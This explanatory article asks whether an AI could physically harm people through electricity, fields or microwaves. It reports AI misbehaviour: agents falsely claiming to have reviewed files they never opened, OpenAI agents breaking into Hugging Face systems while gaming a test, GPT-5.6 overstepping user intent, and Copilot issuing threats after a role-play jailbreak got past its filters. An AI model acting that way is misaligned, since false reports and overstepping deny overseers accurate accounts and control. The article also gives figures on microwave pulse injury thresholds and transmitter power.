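# Could an AI harm people through their nerves or through electricity, and what would stop it?

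## What would have to be true for an AI's threat to be real?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot run on these models. Occasionally, a chatbot generates a message that threatens the reader, claiming it can seize devices, control thoughts or cause pain. Whether an AI could carry out such a threat depends on how electricity and radio waves affect nerves and other tissue. It also depends on what equipment the program can access and who authorized that access.

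In February 2024, users of X and Reddit shared a short prompt for Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. In the prompt, quoted in Windows Central's *Meet Microsoft Copilot's "evil twin," SupremacyAGI*, the user asks whether they may still call the chatbot Copilot, because they dislike its new name, SupremacyAGI, and dislike being legally required to answer its questions and worship it. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that would match people across most kinds of mental work.) The new name and the law were made up, but Copilot replied as if both were real. One reply cited a "Supremacy Act of 2024" and claimed that the chatbot could "monitor your every move, access your every device, and manipulate your every thought". It also threatened to hunt the user down with drones, robots and cyborgs, torture them and erase their memories. The punishments for disobedience included a brain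 chip to control the user's thoughts. The Daily Dot's *‘I can unleash my army of cyborgs’* (2024) also quotes Copilot as saying it could easily wipe out the human race. The user who posted the torture threat said it had taken a few tries to get.

Microsoft first told the news site Futurism that the replies were "an exploit, not a feature". Davalos and Bass (2024), in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*, reported a fuller statement, in which the company said that users had crafted a small number of prompts to get past its safety systems and that it had since strengthened its filters. Colin Fraser, a data scientist who had posted a disturbing exchange with Copilot, denied using any trick. His conversation gives that denial some support, since it opened with a plain question about whether to "end it all". The objection is weaker for SupremacyAGI, because the publicly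 available prompt casts the model as a villain. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Exploit Causes Threatening and Manipulative Responses*, an AI-written entry in an incident database, lists the harm as psychological and reputational. None of these accounts describes a hijacked device or a drone.

### Why a model can state a power it lacks

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation that fits the Copilot replies well. In the first stage of training, a model learns to continue documents of every sort, from news stories to forum arguments to novels. To continue a novel well, it has to keep track of what each character wants and how each one talks, so it becomes able to play many characters. Later training refines one of them, the helpful Assistant, whose lines the user reads, but the model can still play the others. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude,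 mapped the characters that several models can play and found evaluators and consultants at one end of the main scale and ghosts and leviathans at the other. Anthropic's shorter summary of the same idea, also titled *The persona selection model*, includes science-fiction machines such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator among the characters. If a prompt establishes that the chatbot is named SupremacyAGI and that the law requires people to worship it, the most likely reply is what a tyrant in a story would say, including claims to have drones.

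For Copilot this is an inference, but an experiment with another model, Claude Opus 4, makes it easier to believe. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of the model's reasoning, up to a mention of a secret goal that it must not reveal, and let the model finish the sentence. It gave the goal as "making paperclips". An AI obsessed with paperclips is a stock figure in writing about AI takeover, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training rewarded that goal in particular. More probably, the model took the goal from stories about AIs. The researchers are unsure how complete their account is, and they leave open whether a model might also have goals of its own behind the character.

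Training also does little to discourage a model from guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to students guessing on a hard exam. Most tests of language models penalise answers that express uncertainty, so a model scores better by guessing plausibly than by answering "I don't know", and developers optimise for the score.

A model can make false statements about its own powers without being provoked. In 2025 the research organisation Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of an OpenAI model that had no tool for running code in the set-up tested. As Marks and colleagues summarise the findings, o3 sometimes said it had run code on its own MacBook Pro, which did not exist. It even described physical slips in using the laptop, such as miscopying a long number because the screen had wrapped it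 onto another line. The o3 that OpenAI released did have a tool for running Python code, according to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini. Whether the statement "I ran the code" could be true therefore depended on the set-up, which a reader could not tell from the statement alone.

The second case, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), involved a version of Claude that ran a small self-service store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It chose stock, set prices and answered customers. On 31 March it described a restocking conversation with a person who did not exist, then claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products to customers itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that a language model cannot wear clothes,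 it tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security staff. It later recovered after inventing a meeting at which security had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what set the episode off. Marks and colleagues attribute both the blazer and the MacBook to the fact that most of the characters a model has learned to play are humans, who wear clothes and own laptops.

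Newer systems also make false claims about what they have done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which twelve recent models were asked to review sets of files, and each model's final report was compared with the log of what it had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file entirely unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews the model explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The tasks were demanding by design, and Smyth and colleagues warn against applying the percentages to other kinds of work. Claiming to have read a file is also a smaller claim than claiming to have an army of cyborgs. The result still bears on threats, because it shows that a model can make a false claim about its own actions even when the log of those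 actions is in the text it is working from.

OpenAI had tried to fix this kind of falsehood after o3. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company blamed graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful, and it began rewarding honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. A chatbot's statement about what it can do is therefore very weak evidence, whether it makes a threat or says "I have no access to your devices", so someone has to inspect the equipment to find out.

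### The chain from output to body

For a message on a screen to become an injury by physical means, six things have to be in place.

1. The model produces an output that amounts to an instruction.
2. A tool, meaning some other piece of software, reads that output and executes it.
3. The tool has permission to do what the output asks.
4. A network path runs from the tool to the equipment in question.
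5. At the far end there is an actuator, a part that turns a signal into a physical effect, such as a motor, valve, speaker, transmitter or electrode.
6. Enough energy reaches the person's body, in a form that the body responds to.

People tend to overlook the second link because a chat window makes it look as if the model itself is acting. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model emits a structured request that names an operation and its details. Code belonging to the developer, or running on Anthropic's servers, carries out the operation and returns the result as text. OpenAI's guide to function calling describes the same division of labour, in which the model suggests an action and the application's code takes it. A chatbot, in the strict sense, returns text to a reader, while an agent is a model connected to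 tools that let it act, for example by running code or using the internet. The same model can serve as either.

The shopkeeper in Project Vend was an agent, and which links it had varied by task. It could change prices on the checkout system, so its output affected what people paid. Its email tool could not send real emails, so its alarmed messages to security reached no one. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that, in the project's second phase, the agent could browse suppliers' websites but had no access to a payment interface. This deliberately withheld the permission link, since a human had to approve every purchase. The agent also had no actuator of any kind, so it could not deliver snacks in person. Employees of Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, restocked the fridge by hand.

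The threat is real only if all six links hold at once, so it cannot be more probable than its least probable link. Any assessment applies to a particular system at a particular time, since a developer can add a tool in an afternoon. A person can also stand in for a missing link, as Andon Labs staff did when they carried stock at the agent's request.

### Five electrical terms

The last link is a matter of physics, and five everyday ideas are enough to follow it.

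Voltage is the push that drives electric charge from one point to another, much as a difference in height drives water down a pipe. It is always a difference between two points. A bird can perch on a bare power line because both its feet are at almost the same voltage, so almost no charge flows through its body.

Current is the amount of charge that flows past a point each second, measured in amperes. A steady current needs a complete loop that leaves the source and returns to it. A person who gets a shock from faulty wiring has become part of that loop.

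Power is the energy delivered each second, measured in watts. With a steady current, it equals voltage multiplied by current. A kettle draws a couple of thousand watts and a simple phone charger perhaps ten. High voltage alone is a poor guide to injury. The spark from a metal doorknob on a dry day involves thousands of volts but does no damage, because very little charge flows, for a very short time, and so it delivers hardly any energy.

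A field is the influence that electric charges and currents have on other charges at a distance. The strength of an electric field is measured in volts per metre, meaning how much the voltage changes over each metre. Currents also produce magnetic fields. Around everyday devices, both kinds of field weaken with distance from the source.

Frequency, measured in hertz, is the number of full back-and-forth cycles a current or field completes per second. Mains electricity runs at 50 or 60 hertz, and Wi-Fi runs at billions. The body responds differently across that range, so a claim about a field's strength means little without the frequency.

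### A worked example

Suppose a model with no tools writes "I will shock you" in a chat window. The first link is loosely present, since the model has produced an output, but the second is missing. The only software that receives the sentence is the part of the web page that puts text on the screen, and it displays the threat like any other text. The threat fails at this point, even if every later link is in place.

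Even if the model had a tool that runs code on a server in a data centre, the tool would need permission to open outside connections and a path from the server into the user's home and onto a device that accepts its commands. If it had both and the device were the user's phone, the available actuators would be a screen, a speaker, a small vibration motor and a few radio transmitters. None of these is an electrode held against the skin, so there is no circuit through which current could flow from the battery, through the user and back. Heaters, implants and industrial machines have different actuators, so the last two links need separate examination for them. The words can still hurt someone who believes them, but that harm occurs through the reader's mind and requires none of the later links.

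### Physics, access and conduct

Arguments about dangerous AI often mix up three questions that need different evidence: whether physics allows the harm, given some device at some distance from a body; whether the system has access to such a device; and whether it would use it. The answers are independent of one another. Mains electricity can kill, but that doesn't show whether a given chatbot can reach a switch. An agent with the password to a building's heating system may never misuse it, and a model that writes at length about killing people may have no access to any such device.

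The physical limits on a threat change least. If a phone cannot produce a field strong enough to make a nerve fire, a smarter program on the same phone cannot either, because the hardware sets the limit. What an AI can access may change with any product update, and people can determine it only by inspecting its tools, accounts and connections, not by asking the chatbot.

Conduct is the hardest condition to establish, because a model's statements about its own intentions are not reliable evidence. Developers instead test for it by watching what agents do. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 reports ability and conduct separately. In cybersecurity tests, two models, Sol and Terra, could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help, though later models might be able to. In separate tests on programming tasks, GPT-5.6 showed a greater tendency than its predecessor,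 GPT-5.5, to go beyond what the user intended. An AI can overstep without a malicious goal. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game a test.

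## Can a computer's electromagnetic field act on a brain?

Every working computer produces weak electric and magnetic fields. Nerve cells signal with electricity, and hospitals use magnetic pulses to make brain cells fire, so a machine could in principle act on a nearby brain. Whether a computer can do so depends on how strong the field inside the head has to be, how fast it can change and still affect brain cells, and how close the source must be.

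### How a field makes a nerve fire

A resting nerve cell keeps the inside of its membrane about 70 millivolts (thousandths of a volt) more negative than the outside. If something reduces that difference by roughly 15 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, sodium ions rush in and the voltage briefly reverses. The reversal triggers the same change in the next stretch of membrane, and a pulse travels down the axon, the long fibre that carries the cell's signals. A smaller voltage change usually fades without producing a pulse.

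An electric field in the tissue around a nerve fibre moves charged particles along the fibre, which can make it fire. Charge builds up against the membrane mainly at the ends and bends of axons, according to *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the brain*, a consensus paper by specialists (Siebner, Funke and colleagues, 2022). A field works best when it runs along a branch towards its tip. A field of 100 V/m puts 100 millivolts across each millimetre of tissue, which is in the right range to make a fibre fire, while a field of 0.01 V/m puts only a hundredth of a millivolt across the same distance.

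The push also has to last, because a membrane stores charge and takes time to fill. Physiologists describe this with two numbers. The rheobase is the weakest current that triggers a pulse if it flows indefinitely, and the chronaxie is the shortest time in which a current twice that strong will do it. A standard approximation links them:

threshold = rheobase × (1 + chronaxie ÷ duration of the push)

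Siebner and colleagues give time constants of around 150–300 microseconds (millionths of a second) for magnetic stimulation of both limb nerves and the brain's motor area. With a chronaxie of 200 microseconds, a push that lasts 200 microseconds must be twice the rheobase, and one that lasts 2 microseconds must be about 100 times the rheobase. An alternating field pushes one way for half a cycle and the other way for the next half. Half a cycle lasts 10,000 microseconds at 50 Hz, much longer than the chronaxie, but only 5 microseconds at 100 kHz. The formula describes single pushes and is only rough for a continuous wave, but faster fields do have to be stronger to stimulate nerves.

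A field usually weakens quickly with distance. *A 50 Hz magnetic field affects hemodynamics, ECG and vascular endothelial function* describes a research device whose coils produce a magnetic field of 180 millitesla (mT, thousandths of a tesla) at the surface. The researchers estimated about 13 mT at 3 cm and 5 mT at 6 cm.

### The weakest fields that people notice

The retina, the light-sensing layer at the back of the eye, is the most sensitive known target. A changing magnetic field can make people see faint flashes, called phosphenes, at the edge of their vision, even with their eyes closed. Phosphenes begin at an induced electric field of about 0.05–0.1 volts per metre (V/m), according to EMF-Portal's online reference page *Low frequency (0.1 Hz–1 kHz)*. The magnetic field outside the head has to reach about 5 millitesla (mT, thousandths of a tesla) at 20 Hz, where the eye responds most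 readily, or about 10 mT at 50 Hz. The Earth's steady magnetic field is far weaker, at 25–65 microtesla (µT, millionths of a tesla), according to Brodić's *Analysis of the Extremely Low Frequency Magnetic Field*.

Phosphenes are harmless and stop when the field does. They appear at lower field levels than any stimulation of nerves in the brain, so the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), a scientific body that recommends exposure limits, uses the phosphene threshold to set its low-frequency limits for the head.

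For decades, estimates of the threshold for phosphenes relied on two small studies, neither with data above 45 Hz. In a double-blind experiment published in 2024, Legros and colleagues exposed 81 volunteers to fields of up to 50 mT at 20, 50, 60 and 100 Hz, in random order. *Spotlight on "Thresholds and Mechanisms of Human Magnetophosphene Perception"* (2025), from Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection (BfS), summarises the results. Some coils covered the eyes, others the back of the head, where the brain processes vision, and others the whole head. Exposing the eyes or the whole head produced phosphenes at every frequency. Exposing only the back of the head produced none at 20 and 50 Hz and weak responses at 60 and 100 Hz, which may have been false positives. Producing phosphenes took stronger induced fields than earlier estimates suggested, so Legros and colleagues judged the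 current limits safe but too conservative.

The threshold is still uncertain. A review cited in ICNIRP's *Gaps in Knowledge Relevant to the "Guidelines for Limiting Exposure"* (2020) estimated it at 56 millivolts per metre, with a confidence interval of 2 to 1,330.

Stimulating peripheral nerves, which lie outside the brain and spinal cord, takes an electric field of a few volts per metre. EMF-Portal associates 50 Hz magnetic fields above 500 mT with serious stimulation of nerves and muscles, including dangerous disturbances of the heart's rhythm. At this frequency, a 500 mT field induces about 6 V/m in a head-sized sphere.

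### Transcranial magnetic stimulation

It takes much more to make the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fire. In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), an operator holds a coil against the scalp and sends a brief, powerful current through it. Wassermann (1998), in *Risk and safety of repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation*, puts the magnetic field at the coil's face at 1.5–2 tesla, around 40,000 times the Earth's. The current has to change within a few hundred microseconds. The magnetic field passes through the skull unimpeded and induces an electric field in the tissue beneath. *The coil orientation dependency of the electric field induced by TMS* lists the mean strength of that field in fourteen brain areas as 69 to 132 V/m with the coil in its standard orientation and up to 138 V/m in the best one.

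Even with the coil touching the head, conventional machines reach only about 1.5–2 cm below the scalp. Deeper regions respond because the cells that fire pass signals on to them. According to the textbook formula for a single loop of wire, a loop with a radius of 4.5 cm that produces 2 tesla at its centre produces about 0.2 mT one metre away, some 10,000 times less. So a hospital stimulator on the other side of a room could not make anyone's cortex fire. An electrode in or on the head avoids this problem by feeding current directly into the tissue.

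TMS also has limited effects on what a person does or feels. A pulse over the motor area makes a hand twitch, and repeated pulses over the speech area can interrupt speech. Wassermann reports studies in which repeated stimulation of the front of the brain slightly changed how happy or sad healthy volunteers said they were. None of these effects is close to putting a chosen thought into someone's head. TMS would also be hard to use secretly, because the coil clicks loudly and vibrates, and the pulses stimulate nerves in the scalp and face.

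The most serious acute danger is a seizure. By June 1996, researchers knew of seven seizures caused by repetitive TMS, which delivers pulses in trains, and a workshop that month drew up safety guidelines. Recent estimates of the risk are low. *MAGNITUDE*, the protocol for a trial in obsessive-compulsive disorder, gives 8 seizures per 100,000 sessions, and *The impact of Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation (TMS) on seizure course* cites guidelines that put the risk below 0.03%. Another protocol, *Brain oscillation-synchronized stimulation for major depression*, reports twelve seizures in more than 1,000 papers from 1999 to 2020, one of which may not have been a true seizure.

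For adults with epilepsy, the crude estimates are far higher, at 2.9% to 3.6%, according to *Clinical Utility of Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation (TMS) in the Presurgical Evaluation*. The review *Advancements in Clinical Applications of Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Using Different Coil Configurations* explains that the risk also depends on the frequency, intensity and number of pulses. Yet several early teams tried to provoke seizures in patients with epilepsy to find where the seizures began, and mostly failed. Wassermann thinks this was probably because most of those patients were taking anticonvulsants. All these figures apply to a powered coil against the head.

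### What a computer's field amounts to

The comparison with a computer needs one formula. It follows from Faraday's law, which ICNIRP (2014) names as the basic physical law behind induced electric fields. Treat the head as a sphere of radius r in an even magnetic field of peak strength B that alternates f times a second. The voltage around the widest loop of the head equals the area of the loop, πr², multiplied by the fastest rate at which the field changes, 2πfB. Dividing by the distance around the loop, 2πr, gives the induced electric field:

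E = πfrB

The formula treats the head as a uniform sphere, so its result may be off by a factor of a few. For example, a 5 mT field at 20 Hz produces phosphenes, but the formula gives only 0.025 V/m for a head of radius 0.08 m, which is half the lower end of the accepted threshold.

Measured values for laptops come from Bellieni, Pinto and colleagues (2012), in *Exposure to electromagnetic fields from laptop use*, who tested five common models. Their readings ranged from 1.8 to 6 µT. The study was concerned with laptops held against the body, and a user's head is normally farther away, so 1 µT is a reasonable round figure. At 50 Hz this gives

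E = 3.14 × 50 × 0.08 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000013 V/m.

That is about 4,000 times below the phosphene threshold and 8 million times below a TMS field of 100 V/m. Across a millimetre of nerve fibre, it amounts to 13 billionths of a volt, when the membrane needs a change of some 15 thousandths. The same calculation covers stronger sources:

| Source | Frequency | Magnetic field | Induced field in the head | Comparison |
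|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near a laptop | 50 Hz | 1 µT | 0.000013 V/m | 4,000 times below the phosphene threshold |
| Highest laptop reading | 50 Hz | 6 µT | 0.000075 V/m | about 660 times below it |
| One wire carrying 50 A, at 0.5 m | 50 Hz | 20 µT | 0.00025 V/m | 200 times below it |
| One conductor carrying 10,000 A, at 1 m | 50 Hz | 2 mT | 0.025 V/m | half of it |
| Near a switching power supply (assumed value) | 100 kHz | 1 µT | 0.025 V/m | about 540 times below the public limit |

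The 50-ampere wire is a deliberately pessimistic estimate for a powerful desktop computer. A machine that draws 600 watts at 12 volts needs 50 amperes, and the field around a single straight wire, in tesla, is 0.0000002 times the current in amperes divided by the distance in metres. In a real machine, the return current flows through a nearby conductor and cancels much of the field. A program can shape the field to some extent by varying the processor's workload, which changes the rhythm of the current, but it cannot make the power supply deliver more current than the hardware allows.

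The 10,000-ampere conductor is industrial equipment, and its field is not far below the level that causes phosphenes. It produces 2 mT at 1 m, while phosphenes at 50 Hz need about 10 mT, which the field would reach at 20 cm. Comparing the fields directly is safest because it needs no model of the head. No laptop carries anything like that current, but some workplace equipment does. *Occupational Exposure to Electromagnetic Fields* describes a spot-welding machine that runs at tens of thousands of amperes, whose field exceeds the European Union's action levels for workers within 0.4 m of the electrode.

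Many power supplies switch current on and off tens or hundreds of thousands of times a second, which adds faster fields. At 100 kHz, a field of 1 µT induces 0.025 V/m, 2,000 times the figure at 50 Hz. The phosphene threshold applies to slow fields and rises steeply above 20 Hz, so it is the wrong comparison here, even though the two figures look close. For fast fields, ICNIRP's *Guidelines for Limiting Exposure to Electromagnetic Fields (100 kHz to 300 GHz)* (2020) set the public limit at 0.000135 V/m multiplied by the frequency in hertz, or 13.5 V/m at 100 kHz. This limit and the field induced by a given magnetic field both rise in proportion to frequency, so by the simple formula, the magnetic field at the head would have to be about 0.5 mT to reach the limit at any frequency from 100 kHz to 10 MHz.

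Bellieni and colleagues, however, estimated that a laptop's external power supply can induce currents above the recommended limits. They used a computer model of the body to calculate the currents that one laptop and its power supply induce in a user, including a pregnant user and her fetus. With the laptop close to the body, its currents were 34% to 50% of ICNIRP's recommended values. The power supply induced current densities 71% to 483% above ICNIRP's 1998 limit in the adult and 182% to 263% above it in the fetus. That is a good reason not to rest a power supply on one's lap, but it doesn't show that the supply makes nerves fire. ICNIRP sets its limits below the levels that produce effects, and the study reports calculated currents, not symptoms. The results also concern equipment close to the trunk, and the field weakens with distance.

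### Why radio waves heat tissue

Wi-Fi and mobile phones use much higher frequencies. At 2.4 GHz, a common Wi-Fi frequency, the field reverses every 0.2 billionths of a second, far too quickly for a nerve's membrane to charge. Even at 10 MHz, half a cycle lasts only 0.05 microseconds, and the formula for single pushes gives a threshold about 4,000 times the rheobase. Heating rises with the square of the field, so a field that strong would release 16 million times as much heat as one at the rheobase. It would burn the tissue long before it made a nerve fire. According to ICNIRP, the tingling people feel at around 100 kHz gives way to warmth by 10 MHz, where its limits for nerve stimulation end.

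The field produces heat by making water molecules rotate and pushing ions back and forth, so that both collide with their neighbours. Microwave pulses from purpose-built transmitters raise separate questions, but their effects also start with heat.

ICNIRP sets its limits on whole-body heating at a fraction of an exposure that might cause harm. It assumes that absorbing 4 watts per kilogram of body weight, averaged over 30 minutes, raises the body's core temperature by 1 °C. The public limit is one-fiftieth of that rate, or 0.08 watts per kilogram. Because absorbed power is hard to measure, ICNIRP also converts the public limit into the power arriving per square metre, which is 10 watts at frequencies above 2 GHz.

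At 1 m from a Wi-Fi transmitter that sends out 0.1 watts equally in all directions, the power is spread over a sphere with an area of 12.6 m², so each square metre receives about 0.008 watts. This is about 1,250 times below the limit, and the exposure would still be below it if the antenna favoured one direction. A resting adult produces about 1 watt of heat per kilogram, so a 70 kg person produces 700 times the transmitter's entire output.

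A phone held against the ear is a harder case because distance no longer weakens the field. The local limit ICNIRP uses for the head is 2 watts per kilogram, averaged over 10 grams of tissue. ICNIRP estimates that harmful heating could occur at 20 watts per kilogram or more.

### The case for effects of weak fields

A pulse too weak to make a neuron fire still shifts its voltage, and Siebner and colleagues accept that such shifts can affect neural activity already under way. Researchers who suspect that everyday fields act on the body have proposed several ways this could happen, and ICNIRP treats some of these as open questions in its review of knowledge gaps.

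Networks of neurons might detect fields too weak for single neurons to detect, by adding up many small shifts. A 2007 World Health Organization review mentioned a lower bound of 1 millivolt per metre for this, but described 10–100 as more likely. ICNIRP notes that effects might therefore occur below its limit of 100 millivolts per metre, and that few researchers have followed up the question. Even 1 millivolt per metre is about 80 times the field in the laptop example and 13 times the field from the highest laptop reading.

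The worked comparison doesn't cover another proposed mechanism, in which the magnetic field acts directly. Some chemical reactions pass through a stage with two unpaired electrons, and a magnetic field can alter how those electrons behave. Migrating birds may sense direction this way. According to the WHO review, fields much below 50 µT are unlikely to matter through this mechanism, because the Earth's field is already about that strong. Some later work suggests greater sensitivity, but no one has confirmed an effect on health. Humans also carry tiny crystals of magnetite, a magnetic mineral whose function in the body is unknown.

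The most persistent evidence of harm concerns childhood leukaemia. Studies of homes have repeatedly found a modestly higher risk where the average magnetic field exceeds 0.3–0.4 µT, a level below the laptop readings. In 2002 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified these fields as possibly carcinogenic, largely because of this association. But the association is weaker in newer studies, animal experiments do not support it, and chance, bias or some other factor could explain it. Even if the fields do cause leukaemia, they do so rarely and after long exposure, so nobody could use them to hurt a chosen person on command.

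Other papers report immediate changes. *A 50 Hz magnetic field affects hemodynamics, ECG and vascular endothelial function* was a pilot trial of a device that exposed arteries to an estimated 5 to 13 mT, 5,000 to 13,000 times the field in the laptop example. *Mobile Phone Chips Reduce Increases in EEG Brain Activity* starts from the claim that phone fields increase the brain's electrical activity. A change in a brain recording would not by itself be an injury, since recordings also change whenever a person closes their eyes.

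ICNIRP generally accepts a reported effect only if other researchers have verified it, in work of sufficient quality that fits current scientific understanding. Experiments on volunteers can reveal an effect even if no one can explain it, so the search isn't limited to mechanisms that scientists already accept. According to ICNIRP, those experiments show no substantiated effect on mood, thought or behaviour below its low-frequency limits, apart from the nerve stimulation that can occur when someone touches a conducting object in a field.

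### The Loos patent

People who believe that screens can control minds often cite US patent 6,506,148, which Hendricus Loos obtained on 14 January 2003. If its central claim were true, it would matter a great deal for AI. Any web page can already make a screen flicker, so the only doubt is whether the body would respond as the patent claims.

In the abstract of *Nervous system manipulation by electromagnetic fields from monitors* (2003), Loos reports physiological effects "in a human subject" after weak fields pulsing near 0.5 or 2.4 Hz reached the skin. He attributes them to a "sensory resonance", a rhythm that the nervous system responds to unusually strongly. He adds that many computer monitors and television tubes emit strong enough pulsed fields when the picture pulses. *Direct brain stimulation by monitor pulses*, a 2003 blog post on The Longest Now, lists drooping eyelids, a clenched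 stomach, distorted vision and arousal among the reactions. It also quotes Loos's warning that the image pulses could be too weak to notice, which "opens a way for mischievous application".

The monitor's fields are too weak to make nerves fire directly. Slow magnetic pulses induce little electric field. At 2.4 Hz, a smoothly varying magnetic field of 1 µT induces about 0.0000006 V/m in the head, some 80,000 times below the phosphene threshold. A pulse with sharp edges would induce a stronger field, but the gap to the threshold is very large. The body also largely shields its interior from the monitor's electric field. At mains frequency, the field inside the body is several hundred thousand to a million times weaker than the one outside, according to EMF-Portal, and slower fields penetrate even less.

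Loos's idea of a resonance is harder to rule out by calculation, because weak pulses at the right frequency can build up a large response. The idea therefore needs evidence, and the abstract gives little. It refers to one subject and mentions no comparison with a switched-off screen, which matters because a person who expects to feel drowsy may well feel drowsy. Legros and colleagues, by contrast, needed 81 volunteers and a double-blind procedure to establish an effect as small as a few faint flashes.

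The patent does not confirm that the claimed effect is real. A Sense of Place Magazine's *Screens can Manipulate the Nervous System* correctly defines a patent as a right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, in exchange for disclosing it. Examiners check whether the invention is new, useful and not obvious, and whether a skilled person could carry it out from the description. They can challenge a claim that seems hard to believe, but they do not normally repeat the inventor's experiments.

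The abstract mentions no replication by another laboratory. A replication that met ICNIRP's standard would have made the 2.4 Hz effect a substantiated effect on the nervous system below the limits, and ICNIRP recognised no such effects in 2020. Its review starts at 1 Hz, so it does not cover the slower rhythm. A new test would need to use current equipment, because Loos was writing about monitors that included television tubes, which run at thousands of volts, and the flat screens of laptops and phones have no such tube.

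## Can microwave devices injure a brain?

Microwaves, the band of radio waves that includes Wi-Fi, affect the head by heating it, but ordinary signals heat it only very slightly. A short, very strong pulse can warm tissue so suddenly that it creates a pressure wave, which a person may hear as a click. Some scientists and officials suspect that weapons using such pulses injured American diplomats and spies in the cases known as Havana syndrome. Others doubt that any attack took place.

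### How a pulse becomes a click

The American scientist Allan Frey described the effect in 1961 and 1962. People standing up to hundreds of feet from a radar heard chirps, buzzes or clicks. Researchers argued about the cause for more than a decade before most of them accepted an explanation based on heat, according to *Computational modeling investigation of pulsed high peak power microwaves* (Dagro, Wilkerson and colleagues, 2021).

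The pulse raises the temperature of tissue in the head by about a millionth of a degree Celsius. The warmed tissue expands slightly, faster than the tissue around it can move aside, so the pressure rises. Foster, Garrett and Ziskin (2021) calculate in *Can the Microwave Auditory Effect Be “Weaponized”?* that each millionth of a degree adds about 1 pascal (Pa), roughly a hundred-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. The pressure wave bounces off the skull, makes it ring at 7,000–10,000 hertz and reaches the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that detects sound. The sound arises inside the head, so a microphone in the room would not pick it up.

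The pulse has to be short because pressure leaves the heated region at the speed of sound, about 1,500 metres per second in tissue. A 1 GHz wave deposits most of its energy in the outer 1.9 cm or so, and pressure crosses that distance in about 13 microseconds. Energy that arrives within that time adds to the pressure wave, while energy that arrives more slowly mostly warms the tissue. The strength of the click therefore depends on the energy in each short pulse, not on the transmitter's average power.

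In the few experiments on people, the threshold for hearing microwave pulses was about 0.02–0.4 joules per square metre per pulse, which corresponds to pressures of 0.1–3 Pa in the head. An engineer told Foster or one of his co-authors about standing in the main beam of an old military radar with a peak power of 1.9 million watts. He was 45 m from the antenna, where each pulse delivered about 0.3 joules per square metre, and he found the sounds "obvious and distracting but not distressing".

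### How much stronger a harmful pulse would be

Dagro and colleagues, at US Army and Air Force laboratories and partner institutions, simulated much stronger pulses in a detailed model of the human head. The pulses lasted 5 microseconds at 1 GHz. The upper rows of this table combine their results with the hearing thresholds, and the lower rows show where they thought injury might begin.

| Energy per square metre in one pulse | Peak pressure in the head | Possible effect |
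|---|---|---|
| 0.02–0.4 joules | 0.1–3 Pa | A person hears a click |
| 50 joules | 10,000 Pa or somewhat more | Probably too weak to damage the brain |
| 75 joules | Tens of thousands of Pa | Pressures like those in American football collisions |
| 500 joules | More than 100,000 Pa | Bubbles might form and collapse in brain tissue |

The 75-joule pulse carries roughly 190 to 3,750 times the energy needed for a person to hear a pulse, but it would heat the brain by only about a thousandth of a degree. Any injury would come from the pressure wave, which in the model converges deep in the brain, like light focused by a curved mirror.

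It is uncertain whether such a pulse would cause an injury. The simulated brain stretched at most a tenth as much as it does at established injury thresholds, so the concern rests on the pressure alone. Foster and colleagues find the football comparison hard to interpret, because the microwave pressures are much briefer and peak in small regions. They also point out that doctors send ultrasound with peak pressures above 100,000 Pa into selected parts of the brain without significant reported harm. But ultrasound at those frequencies is a different kind of exposure, and nobody has tested the extreme microwave pulses on people. One study found cognitive deficits in rodents after very strong pulses, but no other laboratory has replicated it.

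The inner ear may be more vulnerable than the brain. The engineer James Lin, who proposed that the Frey effect might explain Havana syndrome, suggested that 20 Pa would cause injury, based on the loudness at which noise damages hearing. That is only about seven times the top of the range for hearing a pulse. Foster and colleagues think that strong pulses could cause unpleasant, possibly reversible disturbances of hearing and balance while still far too weak to damage brain tissue.

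Exposure limits based on average heating do not exclude such pulses. At 1 GHz, the guideline that Dagro and colleagues cite allows 9,000 joules per square metre over 30 minutes, so a single 75-joule pulse is less than 1% of that limit.

### The transmitter

Dagro and colleagues calculate that a source would need a peak power of about 8 million watts and an antenna that concentrates the beam 10,000-fold to produce the 50-joule pulse at a distance of 25 m. Some commercial and military systems reach that power, but by the textbook formula, an antenna would need an area of about 70 square metres to concentrate a 1 GHz beam that strongly.

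A smaller antenna spreads the beam more, so the source must be more powerful. An antenna measuring 30 by 50 cm, which would fit in a large backpack, concentrates a 1 GHz beam only about 20-fold. It would need a source of nearly 4 billion watts at 25 m, or about 6 million watts at 1 m. Higher frequencies give a tighter beam from the same antenna, but a 10 GHz wave deposits most of its energy in the outer 2 mm of tissue, so little reaches the brain directly.

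Average power is much less of an obstacle. An 8-million-watt pulse lasting 5 microseconds carries only 40 joules, so a device that sent one every second would average 40 watts, which a battery can supply. The hard part is releasing the energy that quickly and aiming it.

### The case that Havana syndrome involves a weapon

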